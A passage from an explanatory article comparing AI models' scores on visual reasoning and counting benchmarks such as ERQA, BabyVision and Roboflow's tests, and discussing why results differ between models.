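| RealWorldQA (questions about everyday scenes) | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| ERQA (questions about scenes a robot might face) | 62.5% | 65.5% |

RealWorldQA may have had little room left for improvement, but ERQA had plenty. All three tests have definite answers, so the ease of checking an answer can't explain the difference by itself. The supply of questions might explain it, because a computer can generate tangled-line puzzles along with their answers, while someone has to photograph a kitchen and write down what is in it.

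Two models that are about equally good at science can also score very differently on these puzzles. In Qwen's results, Claude Opus 4.6 got 91.3% on a test of graduate-level science and 12.6% on BabyVision, while Qwen3.8-27B got 89.2% and 65.7%. The evolutionary age of line-tracing is the same whichever model is tested, so it can't explain a fivefold difference. The most likely reason is that only one developer had worked on this kind of puzzle, though only the companies know what they trained on.

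Counting in real photographs seems to be improving too. Roboflow's *Qwen3.7 Plus vs Qwen3.8 Max* reports tests from November 2026 in which the older model scored 50.0 for counting and the newer one 81.1. Their scores for identifying things were much closer, at 84.4 and 88.5. The newer model costs ten times as much per picture, so some of the gain may come from its size. Roboflow also tested the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, and counting was still its weakest task, at 64.9%.
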